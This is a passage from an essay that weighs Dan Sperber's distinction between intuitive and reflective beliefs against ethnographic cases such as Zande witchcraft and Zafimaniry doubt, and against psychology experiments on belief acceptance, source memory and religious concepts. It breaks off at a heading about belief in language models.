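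This is what Sperber would expect if "leopards fast" were insulated inside another belief, such as "it is said that leopards fast". But herders who were almost sure that leopards fast would also have good reason to keep watch, since losing a goat is much worse than spending a day guarding it. A thief or a hyena may also come on a Friday. To rule out these explanations, we would need to know what herders did when guarding was difficult. If a family that could guard its animals only six days a week chose a fast day to leave them alone, it would be using the belief as a premise. If the family never gave the fast any weight, even when doing so would have saved a lot of trouble, Sperber's explanation would be more likely.

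### Witches and cows

Sperber and Maurice Bloch had been arguing about such cases for decades when they took the argument online in 2010. In *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, Sperber reports Bloch's position that religious beliefs are typically intuitive, and that for the Zande of central Africa, witches are as obviously part of their surroundings as cows are. Sperber answers that a belief can be familiar and self-evident and still be reflective. He maintains that the Zande always have some awareness of the reasons for their beliefs about witches, including the authority of divination, which rests on the authority of the diviners. He sees no good parallel to this in their beliefs about cows.

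The classic account of the Zande, E. E. Evans-Pritchard's *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), supports each of them in part. Evans-Pritchard found that people mentioned witchcraft almost every day and thought it commonplace. Sometimes an old granary collapsed on people sitting in its shade. The Zande knew that termites had eaten through the supports, but they used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell just when those people were under it. This fits Bloch's description well, since nobody had to consult an authority before thinking of witchcraft.

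But people did consult an oracle to find out who was responsible. A man would give poison to a fowl, ask whether a particular neighbour was bewitching his family, and take the fowl's death or survival as the answer. If the oracle accused the neighbour, the man could send him the fowl's wing, and the neighbour would blow water over it to show that he meant no harm. So, as Sperber says, the belief that *this man* is bewitching my son has an obvious validating context.

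Bloch's comparison with cows is mostly about the general belief that witches exist, and divination does not show that this belief is reflective. A farmer may need a vet to tell him which of his cows is pregnant, but he doesn't believe in cows on the vet's authority. The authority of divination also depended less on diviners than Sperber suggests. A householder could consult the poison oracle without a diviner, and many Zande thought that most of their witch-doctors were frauds but still believed in witches.

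Another of Evans-Pritchard's observations supports Sperber's view better. The Zande held that a man inherits witchcraft from his father, so if one man is a witch, all the men in his clan would seem to be witches too. According to Evans-Pritchard, they saw the sense of this argument but did not accept its conclusion. They may have only half understood the idea of inherited witchcraft and so had no settled view of what it implied. But they also had a strong motive to resist the conclusion, because it would have made witches of many people, possibly including themselves.

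### Where the Zafimaniry stopped talking

Bloch's own evidence comes from the Zafimaniry, who live in the forests of Madagascar. In 2003 he organised group discussions about the mind with villagers who had little or no schooling. In *Doubting among the Zafimaniry* (2010), he reports that they told him thought does not require language. When he pretended to doubt this, they pointed out that a deaf man in the village could not speak but clearly could think.

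Bloch asked people whether animals think. They said that pigs do, because when a pig sees someone come out of a house with a basket of taro, it rushes over expecting the peelings. The conversation became a game in which people predicted Bloch's next question and answered it themselves. They said that even fleas think, since fleas hide in the seams of clothes to avoid capture. When Bloch asked about trees, people became quieter, and most said that trees do not think. An old friend of Bloch's argued that they do, because roots that meet rock grow towards wet soil, though Bloch doubts that his friend believed this.

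Bloch also asked about sleep. Everyone agreed that a sleeper is "as if dead" and cannot think, because all activity stops at death. But the Zafimaniry also make offerings to their dead, fear their displeasure, and say that ancestors come in dreams to ask for rituals. Bloch asked how an ancestor could visit someone who was as if dead. The joking stopped, and several people said this was a difficult subject. Then two or three senior people suggested that the spirits of others could be active in a sleeper's head, and the rest nodded. Only senior men spoke now, although both sexes and nearly all ages had joined in earlier, with older women saying the most.

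A respected man from a nearby village then joined them and contradicted much of what they had said. He claimed that the spirits in dreams were *ambiroa*, although everyone had been using the usual word, *fanahy*. The villagers approved of his views just as they had approved of the earlier ones, and kept saying *fanahy*.

Bloch now thinks the nods meant that the villagers were agreeing to remain in doubt and leave such questions to people in authority. He had at first taken the nods to mean that the elders had removed the doubt, but he decided this could not be right because the visitor's contradictions would then have caused confusion. The villagers' doubt about dreams was a way of ending the inquiry, unlike their doubt about trees, which had been a step towards finding out.

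Sperber suggests that the elders' authority was enough to make the villagers sure the belief was true, but that they were unsure of its content. On his reading, Bloch's questions had forced them to notice that they did not know what some of the commitments behind their rituals meant.

The villagers' approval of two incompatible explanations is some evidence for Sperber, since they are unlikely to have stored both as plain fact. But it is evidence only about how they held the explanations. They could still have believed, as plain fact, that ancestors come in dreams and want offerings. Similarly, most people are certain that their phones receive messages, although they don't know how. They might nod politely at two engineers' different accounts and would still expect the next message to arrive.

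José-Luis Guijarro, commenting on Bloch's post, thinks there was only one kind of doubt, and that people stopped because they had reached a subject they considered dangerous. They may also have stopped out of politeness to their elders, or because they were tired of a guest who kept asking tricky questions. For example, Bloch had falsely claimed to have dreamt of his son, who was alive in England, and asked whether this meant his son had come to him. Bloch allows that the two kinds of doubt may involve similar states of mind and differ only in their place in the conversation. If so, the conversations are poor evidence for two kinds of mental state.

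People may feed the dead without assuming that the dead are still there, so the offerings may not be better evidence of belief than the talk. Rita Astuti, who studied a similar contradiction among the Vezo in another part of Madagascar, argues in *What happens after death* that for the dead to survive, people must keep them alive in their minds. If offerings are one way of doing this, a villager may make an offering to sustain an idea that he would not otherwise have taken for granted.

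### Compost and rum

In a comment below Sperber's essay, Bloch objected to sorting beliefs into kinds at all. He argued that knowledge is always part of a flow of talk and action, and that it changes as people's circumstances change. One of his two examples is a gardener who puts compost on his cabbages without thinking about who advised him to. When the cabbages don't grow properly, the gardener realises he cannot fully explain how compost helps. He asks a biochemist, gets lost when the biochemist begins to explain, and listens again when the biochemist tells him what to do.

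In the second example, a man who believes in the power of ancestors always pours a little rum on the ground before drinking, as everyone he knows does. When he falls ill, he tries to remember whether he once forgot to do it. He asks a wise man why ancestors should like rum, only half understands the answer, and does what he is told. Bloch sees no important difference between the two men. Both start with what looks like a plain belief and find, when they examine it, that they rely on others and understand only part of it. Bloch concludes that "we always live in a semi-propositional world", and that beliefs about ancestors are not a special case.

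Sperber agrees that people can start looking for reasons for any intuitive belief they are conscious of, but he thinks it is much harder for them to discover that they never understood the belief. He also thinks that people would not survive long without plain, well-understood information about their environment.

Sperber's reply to another commenter explains how a half-understood belief differs from a vague one. "This thing is blue" may be neither true nor false of something whose colour is on the border between blue and another colour, but we can say which cases are unclear. Sperber thinks nobody can say what would make the doctrine of the Trinity true without repeating the doctrine. Bloch's gardener understands his belief by this standard. He does not know why compost helps, but he knows what would count against his belief, such as a composted bed that did no better than an uncomposted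 one beside it.

The belief about rum is less definite. As Paulo Sousa pointed out in the same discussion, it does not specify which misfortunes will follow a missed libation, or when. But many ordinary beliefs about people are no more specific. A woman may believe that her mother-in-law makes trouble if nobody offers her a drink, without knowing what sort of trouble. If the rum pourer thinks of his ancestors as touchy relatives, he may understand his belief well enough for ordinary purposes. The belief could then be intuitive and still fit Sperber's claim that people never hold half-understood contents intuitively.

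Sperber considers compost an unclear case. When he had a garden, he used compost partly to be like other compost users and unlike people who used chemicals. He prefers to compare pouring rum with watering plants. Suppose gardeners heard of a society with the same climate and soil where people didn't water their plants or have any other way to stop them drying out. They would be puzzled or incredulous, and would expect the plants there to do worse. If rum pourers heard of a society where nobody poured rum, Sperber thinks they would not be very surprised, or sure that the society must suffer as a result. He argues that whenever they pour rum, they are at least slightly aware of following a custom of their own people.

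This is a useful prediction, but Sperber gives no observations of how rum pourers react, and the reaction he expects would not settle the matter. A man who takes it as plain fact that his grandfather wants rum need not think that other people's grandfathers do, so he may not be surprised that other people don't pour it. A more informative test would be to tell him about a cousin who has the same ancestors, has never poured them any rum, and is thriving. If he holds the belief as plain fact, this should puzzle him as much as healthy plants in dry soil would puzzle a gardener. He might suspect that the cousin pours rum in secret, or expect trouble soon. If he shrugs and says that pouring rum is just what one does, his belief is more likely to be reflective.

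### Forgotten sources and common knowledge

György Gergely, a psychologist who studies how infants learn from others, joined the debate on the Cognition and Culture site a few weeks later. He asked whether someone who holds a reflective belief on authority must remember who told her. He doubted it, because young children are bad at remembering where they learned things.

Gergely also observed that people often defer to common knowledge rather than to a particular authority. Someone asked why she believes that a corkscrew is for opening wine bottles, or that witches travel on brooms, may reply that everybody knows it. Gergely wondered whether this was the same as deferring to a teacher, and whether the mind might have a special format for contents that people can justify by deferring to others.

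Sperber answers that the believer need not remember the source, but only has to keep believing that it was authoritative. He treats common knowledge the same way, since "it is said that" or "the wisdom of the elders" can serve as a validating context. He therefore sees no need for a special format, though he admits that simplicity is not a decisive argument against one. He also doubts that all of Gergely's cases involve beliefs. A child who learns that the word "stone" refers to stones has learned to use and understand the word, and only a philosopher or a linguist is likely to have a belief about what it refers to.

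These answers make the theory more realistic but also harder to test in the field. If "everybody knows that" is a sufficient validating context, people can offer one for almost anything they have learned from others. If asked why he thinks leopards eat goats, a Dorze herder might well say that everybody knows it. His answer would show that he could give a reason when asked, but not that he had stored the reason with the belief. Asking may even create the attitude the ethnographer is looking for. Sperber himself notes that Bloch's conversations encouraged the villagers to think reflectively about all the beliefs they discussed, including the intuitive ones.

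Gergely pointed out that Bloch seemed to rely on how it feels to hold a belief when he compared witches with cows. Sperber agreed that such feelings cannot show whether a belief is intuitive or reflective, because introspection may not reveal how the mind represents it. This is a good reply to Bloch, but it weakens Sperber's own argument about the Zande, which relied on their awareness of reasons, because that awareness is then only a fallible sign of which kind of belief they hold.

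Gergely's last question was whether children approach religious mysteries differently from technical statements they don't yet understand. Sperber doubts it, because he does not see how a child could know which statements will later become clear. He thinks this helps religious ideas spread, because children accept them as they accept other obscure information that is likely to become clear and useful. By the time children realise, perhaps in adolescence, that the ideas will remain mysterious, they have come to value them for other reasons.

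### Looking for use instead of asking for reasons

Ethnographers often discard the details that would help settle the question. Sperber complained in 1982 that they combine what people say in ritual, in court, in ordinary conversation and in answer to questions, and present it all as one uniform worldview. Even a plain assertion may be a quotation. Evans-Pritchard records a Nuer man, in what is now South Sudan, who spoke of his sacrifices as a kind of ransom. The man may have been giving his own opinion, but Sperber suggests he may instead have been quoting a traditional formula, so that his critics would have to challenge tradition or leave him alone.

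It would therefore help if fieldworkers recorded who was speaking, to whom, and whether anybody had asked. If people mention a belief only at rituals or in reply to questions, this is some evidence that they hold it reflectively. If they bring it up unasked to explain something else, as the Zande did when they blamed witchcraft for the granary's collapse, they are using it more like an ordinary fact.

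The ethnographer also has to ignore how absurd the belief seems to her. Sperber argued in 1982 that if a belief would be irrational if held as plain fact, that is a reason to think people hold it in some other way. Bloch objects to this kind of reasoning, saying that Sperber, being generous, finds it impossible that people could be so silly as to believe in witches or ancestors. If absurdity were enough to make a belief reflective, no fieldwork could show that somebody held an absurd belief as plain fact, and no evidence could count against the theory.

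Sharp (1987), in *giant fish, giant otters, and dinosaurs*, makes a broader criticism based on a Chipewyan community in northern Canada. He argues that Sperber's approach depends on a model of the brain as linear, like a computer. But evidence about how people use a belief does not depend on any such model. For example, one can find out whether herders ever take advantage of a fast day without knowing how their brains work.

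Fieldworkers could also learn how people hold a belief by watching what happens when they lose confidence in the authority behind it. Suppose a village comes to think its elders made up their account of what the ancestors want. If the villagers stop pouring rum and stop worrying about it, their belief probably depended on the elders' word. If they still wonder, when a child falls ill, whether somebody forgot the rum, they have probably stored the belief as plain fact.

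## What experiments with people show

A psychologist can give people a claim, tell them straight away that it is false, and see whether they still use it, whereas a fieldworker may wait years for a village to lose confidence in its elders. If Sperber is right, people should be able to store "the guide said that the castle is haunted" without also storing "the castle is haunted". They should also treat their reflective beliefs differently from those they hold as plain fact, even when they are equally sure of both.

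### Whether understanding a claim means accepting it

The best-known evidence against the first prediction comes from *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990), which contrasts the views of Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then accept or reject it, while Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes accepting it and that rejecting it takes a further step.

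Gilbert and his colleagues compare the mind to a library. One librarian puts a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on everything else, so a book without a tag is one that nobody has read yet. Another saves time by tagging only the fiction, so a new novel looks like non-fiction until someone reads it. The two librarians end up giving the same answers about their books unless something interrupts them before they have dealt with a new arrival.

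A mind like the second library would treat anything untagged as fact. This fits the regress argument, which concludes that a content does not need a label to be a belief. But it is a problem for Sperber's claim that the words around a content insulate it from being taken as fact. If people accept every claim they understand, including claims inside longer sentences, then each time Mary thought about Peter's belief that the Earth is flat, she would take it as fact until she managed to tag it as false.

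In the first experiment, 35 women at the University of Texas believed they were learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. A computer showed them 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposed Hopi word was nonsense. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the women had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end, the computer asked them questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?"

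The tone made almost no difference to how often the women correctly identified true sentences, which was 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. For false sentences, it reduced correct answers from 55% to 35%. The second librarian would be expected to show the same pattern, mistaking untagged novels for non-fiction but never the reverse.

Only part of the fall supports Spinoza, though. The women called false sentences true 21% of the time without the tone and 33% with it, which accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points. This rise narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = .067). The remaining 8 points came from other wrong answers, such as that they had never seen the sentence. The result also depends on few answers from each woman, since each saw only two false sentences with a tone.

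One rival explanation is that the tone left the women unsure, so they guessed "true". Gilbert and colleagues reply that when the women saw a new sentence, they were more likely to call it false (8%) than true (3%). People who are guessing might also be expected to answer more slowly, but the women were no slower when they mistook interrupted false sentences for true ones.

In the second experiment, 20 women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy or had been sad when he was asked to smile. A tone task reduced correct answers about the false smiles from 65% to 35%, but again did not reduce them for the true ones. It made no difference whether the women learned that a smile was false before or after they saw it. This matters for Sperber, because a warning that comes first should be a good way to insulate what follows. But each woman saw only two interrupted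 false smiles, one with the warning before it and one with the warning after, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

In the third experiment, which used no interruption, thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, such as that it has white fur. Later they sometimes had to speed-read a sentence such as "Glarks have brown fur" and, about ten seconds afterwards, judge whether it was true. Speed-reading the sentence first reduced correct judgements of false sentences from 83.1% to 75.5% and raised correct judgements of true ones from 91.6% to 95.9%.

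Familiarity could explain this result without automatic acceptance. People tend to find a claim more believable if they have met it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. Gilbert and his colleagues point out that students who had earlier judged a false sentence, instead of only reading it, did better the second time, so familiarity does not always mislead. But those students may have remembered their earlier answer.

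### From memory to decisions

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, studied decisions as well as memory. Supporters of automatic acceptance often cite their experiment, in which participants acted as trial judges and read police reports about two crimes, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Half the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers while they read the false statements.

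The distracted participants recommended 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made the crime seem worse. Participants who were not distracted recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) later calculated the effect size in *The Power of the Truth Bias* as f = .68, where .40 already counts as large. In another of the 1993 experiments, people who had to read quickly were also more likely to use false information when they said how much they liked a student.

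Eric Mandelbaum has defended Spinoza's view since 2014. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* points out that people not only take in such information but also use it as a premise in inferences, as they do with beliefs. Sperber himself identifies data-base beliefs by their free use as premises, so he cannot dismiss these results as slips of memory.

He can reply that the participants used the false statements for only one kind of judgement, a few minutes after reading them, which falls short of free use. A statement can also affect a judgement without becoming a premise in it. A reader who reads in a red sentence that the robber threatened a child may be too angry to be lenient, even though she does not think he did it.

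If Gilbert is right, though, his view would support something close to disquotational incontinence, the thesis that people automatically store any claim that their other beliefs imply is true. It would go further, since people would at first accept even claims presented as false. When a claim is presented as true, nothing would prompt the person to tag it as false afterwards, so it would stay in her data-base. You would believe as plain fact that the last train to Oxford leaves at 11:45 as soon as you understood the railway employee who told you so.

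This would not settle the cases of Lisa and Bob, because people cannot accept a claim *by understanding it* if they do not understand it. Sperber's argument from missing concepts would still stand, though he would have to give up his examples of truffles and trains. The women in the Hopi experiment could understand the claims they were given, even though nobody knew what a twyrin was, because they took the sentences to be translations, and the claim that a foreign word means "doctor" is easy to understand.

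### Claims that people reject quickly

Later researchers have found several kinds of claim that people do not seem to accept automatically. The first kind is claims that are informative when false. Someone who hears that a twyrin is not a doctor learns almost nothing, since a twyrin could be anything else. She has almost no way to store this except as "a twyrin is a doctor", tagged as false. But if she hears that George does not own a television, she can think of him as an unusual man who probably reads a lot, so she does not need to store the false sentence with a tag.

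In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) tested this idea by showing 20 Princeton students faces with statements about the people pictured, each marked as true or false. A tone task followed some of the statements. The study replicated Gilbert's result for statements that are uninformative when false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", but the tone had no such effect for statements that are informative when false. The difference between the two kinds of statement was large (η² = .36, where η² is the share of the variation that a factor explains).

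Their second experiment tested whether people can leave a question open. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best". The students learned at once whether some statements were true or false, but had to wait to find out about others. After reading a statement, and before any delayed answer arrived, they had to decide as fast as possible whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was an English word. They took 626 milliseconds on average after statements marked true, 721 after statements marked false, and 698 when they did not yet know. If they had provisionally accepted the undecided statements, they should have recognised "optimist" about as quickly as after the true ones.

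The undecided statements are the strongest part of this evidence, because nothing had told the students to reject them. The students had four seconds to read each statement, so a defender of Spinoza can say that they had already "unaccepted" the ones marked false, but this doesn't explain the results for the undecided ones. Still, how quickly people recognise a word is only indirect evidence of belief. Reading that a statement is true may simply make people think harder about what it means.

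The bias towards truth also depends on how plausible a claim is. In a preregistered study, *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with claims of varying plausibility. They found no bias towards truth for implausible claims, which people instead seemed to treat as false from the start. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) had earlier tested claims about the real world in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*. People mistook false claims for true ones more often than the reverse when the claims were plausible, and less often when they were implausible.

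This is hard to reconcile with Spinoza's theory. If people accept a claim before they assess it at all, an interrupted person should be as likely to go on believing a ridiculous claim as a reasonable one.

People with relevant knowledge reject false claims efficiently even when they are busy, according to Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009). In their later experiments, false sentences interfered with "yes" answers, and true sentences with "no" answers, even though the task had nothing to do with meaning. Without being asked to, the participants apparently checked whether the sentences were true. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation* reviews other evidence of such spontaneous rejection and concludes that people are less gullible than psychologists often claim.

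A defender of the theory can still say that people accept each claim for an instant, then reject it before any interruption can stop them. This version would be much less of a problem for Sperber. He needs people to be able to keep a claim out of the data-base while they think about who said it, and a claim that was in there for a tenth of a second before being rejected would hardly affect their later reasoning.

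### When the label comes loose

Insulation can also fail later, after someone has understood a claim correctly and knows it is false. Pantazi and colleagues used the crime reports again with French-speaking students in Brussels. In their first experiment, 74 students listened to two reports, each read alternately by a man and a woman. The students knew that one speaker told the truth and the other read false statements from unrelated reports. Half the students also had to count every form of the verb *avoir*.

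The false statements affected the students' judgements of the criminals, whether or not the students had been counting verbs. The effect was .48 standard deviations (d) for the distracted students and .57 for the others, where .5 counts as medium. Both groups were also more likely to remember false statements as true than true ones as false. Students who more often remembered false statements as true were more influenced by the false statements when they judged the criminals (r = .36).

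In the second experiment, 43 students read the reports with true statements in green and false ones in red. Afterwards they had to remember the colour of each statement, which tested their memory for the source of a claim because the colour showed where it came from. The students remembered red statements as green more often than green ones as red (d = .65), and distraction again made no difference to this. The bias also appeared in a third experiment, in which 43 undistracted students heard equal numbers of true and false statements.

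A fourth experiment presented the statements one at a time, each with the word "true" or "false" under it, instead of in a story. This time the 43 students were no more likely to mistake false statements for true ones than to mistake true statements for false ones. They could evidently store a claim together with the fact that it was false.

The results are mixed for Sperber. Students who gave a report their full attention still confused false statements with true ones, so distraction while understanding the report is not the main cause. Pantazi and her colleagues think it more likely that people store a claim with its label and later lose the link between them, although they did not test this directly. If so, people can hold "the unreliable speaker said R" without holding R, as Sperber says, but they can come to hold R later if they lose the link.

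Reflective beliefs would also become intuitive if people lost the link between those beliefs and their reasons for holding them. Sperber allows for this, but his opponent can add that if the link is so easily lost, few well-understood beliefs will stay reflective for long unless people keep thinking about their reasons, as scientists do in an argument.

These experiments are all limited because they embed claims in contexts that discredit them, which lets the experimenter see when a person has wrongly accepted one. Sperber and his opponents disagree about contexts that vouch for a claim. In those contexts, as with the train to Oxford, people give the same answer whether or not they have also stored the claim on its own. The first prediction is therefore well supported for claims that people reject, but these experiments hardly test it for claims that people believe.

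### Children who know but cannot say how

Children provide better evidence about believed claims, because they often trust what they hear and then forget who said it. For this reason, Gergely doubted that reflective beliefs must include a record of their source. Gopnik and Graf (1988) let children aged three to five find out what was in a drawer by looking, by being told, or by working it out from a clue. The three-year-olds knew what was in the drawer but often could not say how they had found out. The five-year-olds were much better at saying how they knew.

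Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett (1994) taught children new facts and then asked how long they had known them. Four-year-olds often said they had known the facts for a long time, although they had learned them minutes before. They seem to have remembered the facts but forgotten being taught them.

Young children pay attention to sources while learning. In experiments by Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), three- and four-year-olds heard one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly, calling a ball a shoe, for example. When the two people then gave different names for an object the children had never seen, the children tended to believe the one who had been right. So a child may accept a claim because a reliable person made it, and soon afterwards remember the claim but not who made it.

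The simplest description of such a child is that she has stored the fact without its context. Sperber can reply, as he did to Gergely, that she may still have some vaguer context, such as "people who know say so". The experiments are compatible with this reply but don't require it. Alternatively, the younger children may have remembered the source but found "How do you know?" hard to answer. A child who cannot explain how she knows about the drawer might still stop believing what she was told if the person who told her turned out to be a liar.

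These facts were also simple enough that a child has all the concepts she needs to store them, as with "there is an egg in the drawer". Testing Sperber's claim about Lisa would require teaching children something they only half understand and seeing whether they forget its source more slowly than the source of a simple fact. If children cannot store such information without its context, they should either remember both or forget both.

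### God answers one prayer at a time

The most striking support for the second prediction, that the two kinds of belief behave differently, comes from a study of how people think about God. Barrett and Keil (1996) asked university students what they believed about God and then gave them short stories to understand and remember. Many of the students said that God is everywhere and can do any number of things at once. In one story, a boy swimming in a river gets his leg caught between rocks and prays for help while God is answering another prayer elsewhere. Soon God moves a rock and the boy gets free.

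The story does not say that God dealt with the other prayer first, but many students remembered it saying so. They seemed to think of God as a person who has to finish one job before starting another, and they did not notice that this contradicted what they had just said they believed.

This result is a good candidate for Sperber's distinction. The students defended one idea of God when asked for their beliefs and used another when following a story. If "God is everywhere at once" had been freely available as a premise, it should have stopped them from adding a delay to the story. The idea that a helper can be busy appears to have come to them without reflection.

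*Religious Beliefs as Reflective Elaborations on Intuitions* (Baumard and Boyer, 2013) offers a more general account of religious belief that fits such results. On this account, specialised systems in the mind supply stable intuitions, and other systems produce explicit, often deliberate comments on them. A woman alone in a dark house might have the intuition that somebody is there, and comment on it by saying that her grandmother's spirit is watching over her. In another society she might say that it was a demon. This would explain why religious beliefs look so different around the world but have similar themes. It would also help to explain why they are so hard to refute, since an argument against demons does not remove the intuition that somebody is in the house.

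Baumard and Boyer use "reflective" mainly for the way people produce a belief, whereas Sperber uses it for the way they hold one. A woman could come to treat her own comment on an intuition as a plain fact. For example, she might lay a place for her grandmother at dinner without ever thinking about why she believes in her. Barrett and Keil's result supports the claim that people have an intuitive idea of God underneath the doctrine, but it does not show that they store the doctrine inside another belief.

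One rival explanation is the form of the task. Stories describe one event after another, and readers usually assume that the order matters, so a reader who learns that God was answering a prayer and then helped a boy may put the events in sequence. The students may also have believed the doctrine as plain fact but failed to think of it in time. Barrett and Keil found that when they made students more aware of their theological beliefs, the students treated God less like a human being, as one would expect if part of their difficulty was bringing the doctrine to mind.

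In a later study that did not use stories, Barlev, Mermelstein and German (2017) asked Christian adults to judge whether statements about God were true. Participants were slower and less accurate when Christian teaching conflicted with what people ordinarily assume about persons. The narrative form therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but this design has its own problem, which is clearer in a similar study of science.

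### Slow answers about science

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) gave college students 200 statements from ten areas of science and mathematics and asked them to say as quickly as possible whether each was true. For some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", science and the everyday view that children form first give the same answer. For others, the two conflict. "The Earth revolves around the sun" is true, but the sun appears to move around the Earth. The students were slower and made more mistakes when the two views conflicted, even about ideas they had learned years before.

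The title of their paper states their conclusion, that scientific knowledge suppresses earlier intuitions but does not supplant them. This seems to fit Sperber's account, since he regards scientific beliefs as the best examples of reflective ones. On his view, an educated adult would intuitively believe that the sun moves and reflectively believe that the Earth does. She would be slower to answer because she had to set aside what she took for fact and consult what she had learned.

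But any two competing beliefs can slow people down. A man who moved house last month may hesitate over his new postcode, or write the old one on a form, because he used the old one for 20 years. He learned both postcodes as plain facts and needs no authority or argument to support either. The students' answers show that old and new ideas compete, but they would compete in this way even if both were in the data-base.

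Early intuitions can still compete with what experts have learned. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) found that even biology professors were slower to classify plants than animals as living things. The professors presumably hold it as plain fact that plants are alive, since biologists water plants, breed them and design experiments on that basis every day. A faint idea from childhood that living things move around is enough to explain a short delay.

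Weaker confidence could also explain some of the result. Students may be slightly less sure that the Earth moves than that the moon does, and people generally take longer over answers they are less sure of. An experimenter could check this by asking students how sure they were of each answer. Even if they were equally sure, speed would be a poor measure of the difference Sperber has in mind. Someone can retrieve "everybody knows that truffles are expensive" instantly and take a minute to remember where she left her glasses.

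### "Think" and "believe"

Other psychologists have asked whether ordinary people distinguish between kinds of belief. Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021) gave sentence-completion tasks to people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. In all five places, people tended to use different verbs for religious beliefs and for matter-of-fact ones. An English speaker would be more likely to say that a woman *thinks* that the wine is a merlot but *believes* that Jesus turned water into wine. Speakers of Fante, a language of Ghana, make a similar distinction with *dwen* and *gyi dze*, and Chinese speakers with *rènwéi* and *xiāngxìn*.

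People made the distinction even when the researchers kept the content of the belief the same and changed only the setting, so "believe" does not just go with certain topics, such as gods and miracles. People may still choose the verb by social convention, as they choose between "died" and "passed away" for the same event.

Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) examined the same question beyond religion in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, which reports three studies with 1,843 adults in the United States. They give the example of two people who both believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane has studied the sociology of American politics and uses her belief to predict what markets will do. Jack believes it because of his political identity, and his belief shows his friends where he stands. They call Jane's belief *epistemic*, because its main purpose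 is to be accurate, and Jack's *non-epistemic*.

Vesga and colleagues predicted that people would describe these two believers differently in three ways:

- **Probability.** It sounds natural to say that Jane thinks a Republican victory is 94% likely, but Jack simply believes in it.
- **Control.** Jane can decide to look into *whether* a Republican will win. People may see Jack as having decided to believe *that* a Republican will win.
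- **Verb.** Jane is more likely to "think" it and Jack to "believe" it.

The researchers emphasise that none of these signs is completely reliable, but together they distinguished the two kinds of attribution. Participants also used the distinction to predict what a believer would value and do. The differences remained when the researchers held constant the content of the belief and the believer's certainty. Earlier work had usually compared beliefs about different things. In a 2013 study by Heiphetz and colleagues, for example, adults and children thought that two people could both be right if they disagreed about the prettiest colour, but not if they disagreed about the size of germs. They were less definite about disagreements over how many gods there are. These differences might have come entirely from the topics.

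Vesga and his colleagues controlled for certainty, which answered the objection that "believe" is just a word for weaker or stronger conviction. Task demands are harder to rule out. If readers learn from a story that Jack's belief helps him fit in with his friends, they may expect him to act like someone who wants to fit in. They can form that expectation by thinking about his motives, without supposing that he has a special kind of mental state.

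These studies show how people classify beliefs, not how they store them. Vesga and his colleagues argue that the results indirectly support the view that there are different kinds of belief, because people who regularly make a distinction are probably responding to something real. That is reasonable, but the real difference may not be in how the mind stores beliefs. Gardeners, for example, can tell weeds from flowers quickly and consistently, and the distinction helps them predict what their neighbours will pull up, but it does not correspond to any difference in how plants are built.

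The distinction people draw between "think" and "believe" also differs from Sperber's, since a scientific belief that he would call reflective aims at accuracy as much as Jane's belief does. So if people's distinction does correspond to a real division among mental states, it supports Van Leeuwen's distinction between factual belief and religious credence better than it supports Sperber's.

### Separating embedding from weak belief

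A better experiment would have to make people equally sure of two sets of claims, vary only how they came to believe them, and observe what they did without asking for their reasons. Suppose participants learn 20 facts about an invented island, half by seeing them in blurred photographs and half by hearing them from a guide who has already answered several test questions correctly. The experimenter adjusts the blur until people will bet the same amount on both sets, and checks that they can recall both equally well.

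The participants then plan a day on the island. Nobody mentions the guide or the facts, but a good plan depends on some of the facts. For example, if the only bridge closes at noon, they must cross it in the morning. Suppose they use what they saw but often overlook what the guide told them. Weaker confidence cannot be the reason, because they bet the same on both. This would be evidence that they hold the guide's facts in a way that makes them less available as premises.

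It would not yet be evidence of embedding, since people may just connect facts more easily with things they have pictured. So the experimenter next tells them that the guide had confused this island with another one. Half the participants are busy counting tones when they hear this, and all of them then plan a second day. The two ways of storing the facts lead to different expectations:

- If a participant has stored only "the guide, who is reliable, said that the bridge closes at noon", her new opinion of the guide removes her support for everything he said. Even if she was busy, she should stop hurrying to the bridge.
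- If she has also stored "the bridge closes at noon" on its own, she has to find that belief and correct it. If she was busy, she may go on hurrying to the bridge, although she would say when asked that the guide was wrong.

The second outcome is probably more likely for well-understood facts. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read reports of a warehouse fire. An early message said that a cupboard contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as thick smoke. They had apparently stored the information about the cupboard separately from its source. But the correction also left them with no cause for the fire, and people may prefer a discredited explanation to none. A test using the closing time of a bridge would avoid this problem,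 because the closing time doesn't explain anything else about the island.

The most useful version for Sperber would include a claim that participants only half understand. The guide might say that the northern path crosses *karst*, and add only that karst is dangerous after rain. Most participants would know that karst is a real word, but not that it means a landscape of dissolved limestone. If busy participants kept avoiding the northern path in wet weather after hearing about the guide's mistake, they would have a plain belief containing a half-understood word, as Recanati holds. If they forgot about the karst but still hurried to the bridge, half-understanding would have made the difference Sperber expects.

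## What would count as either kind of belief in a language model

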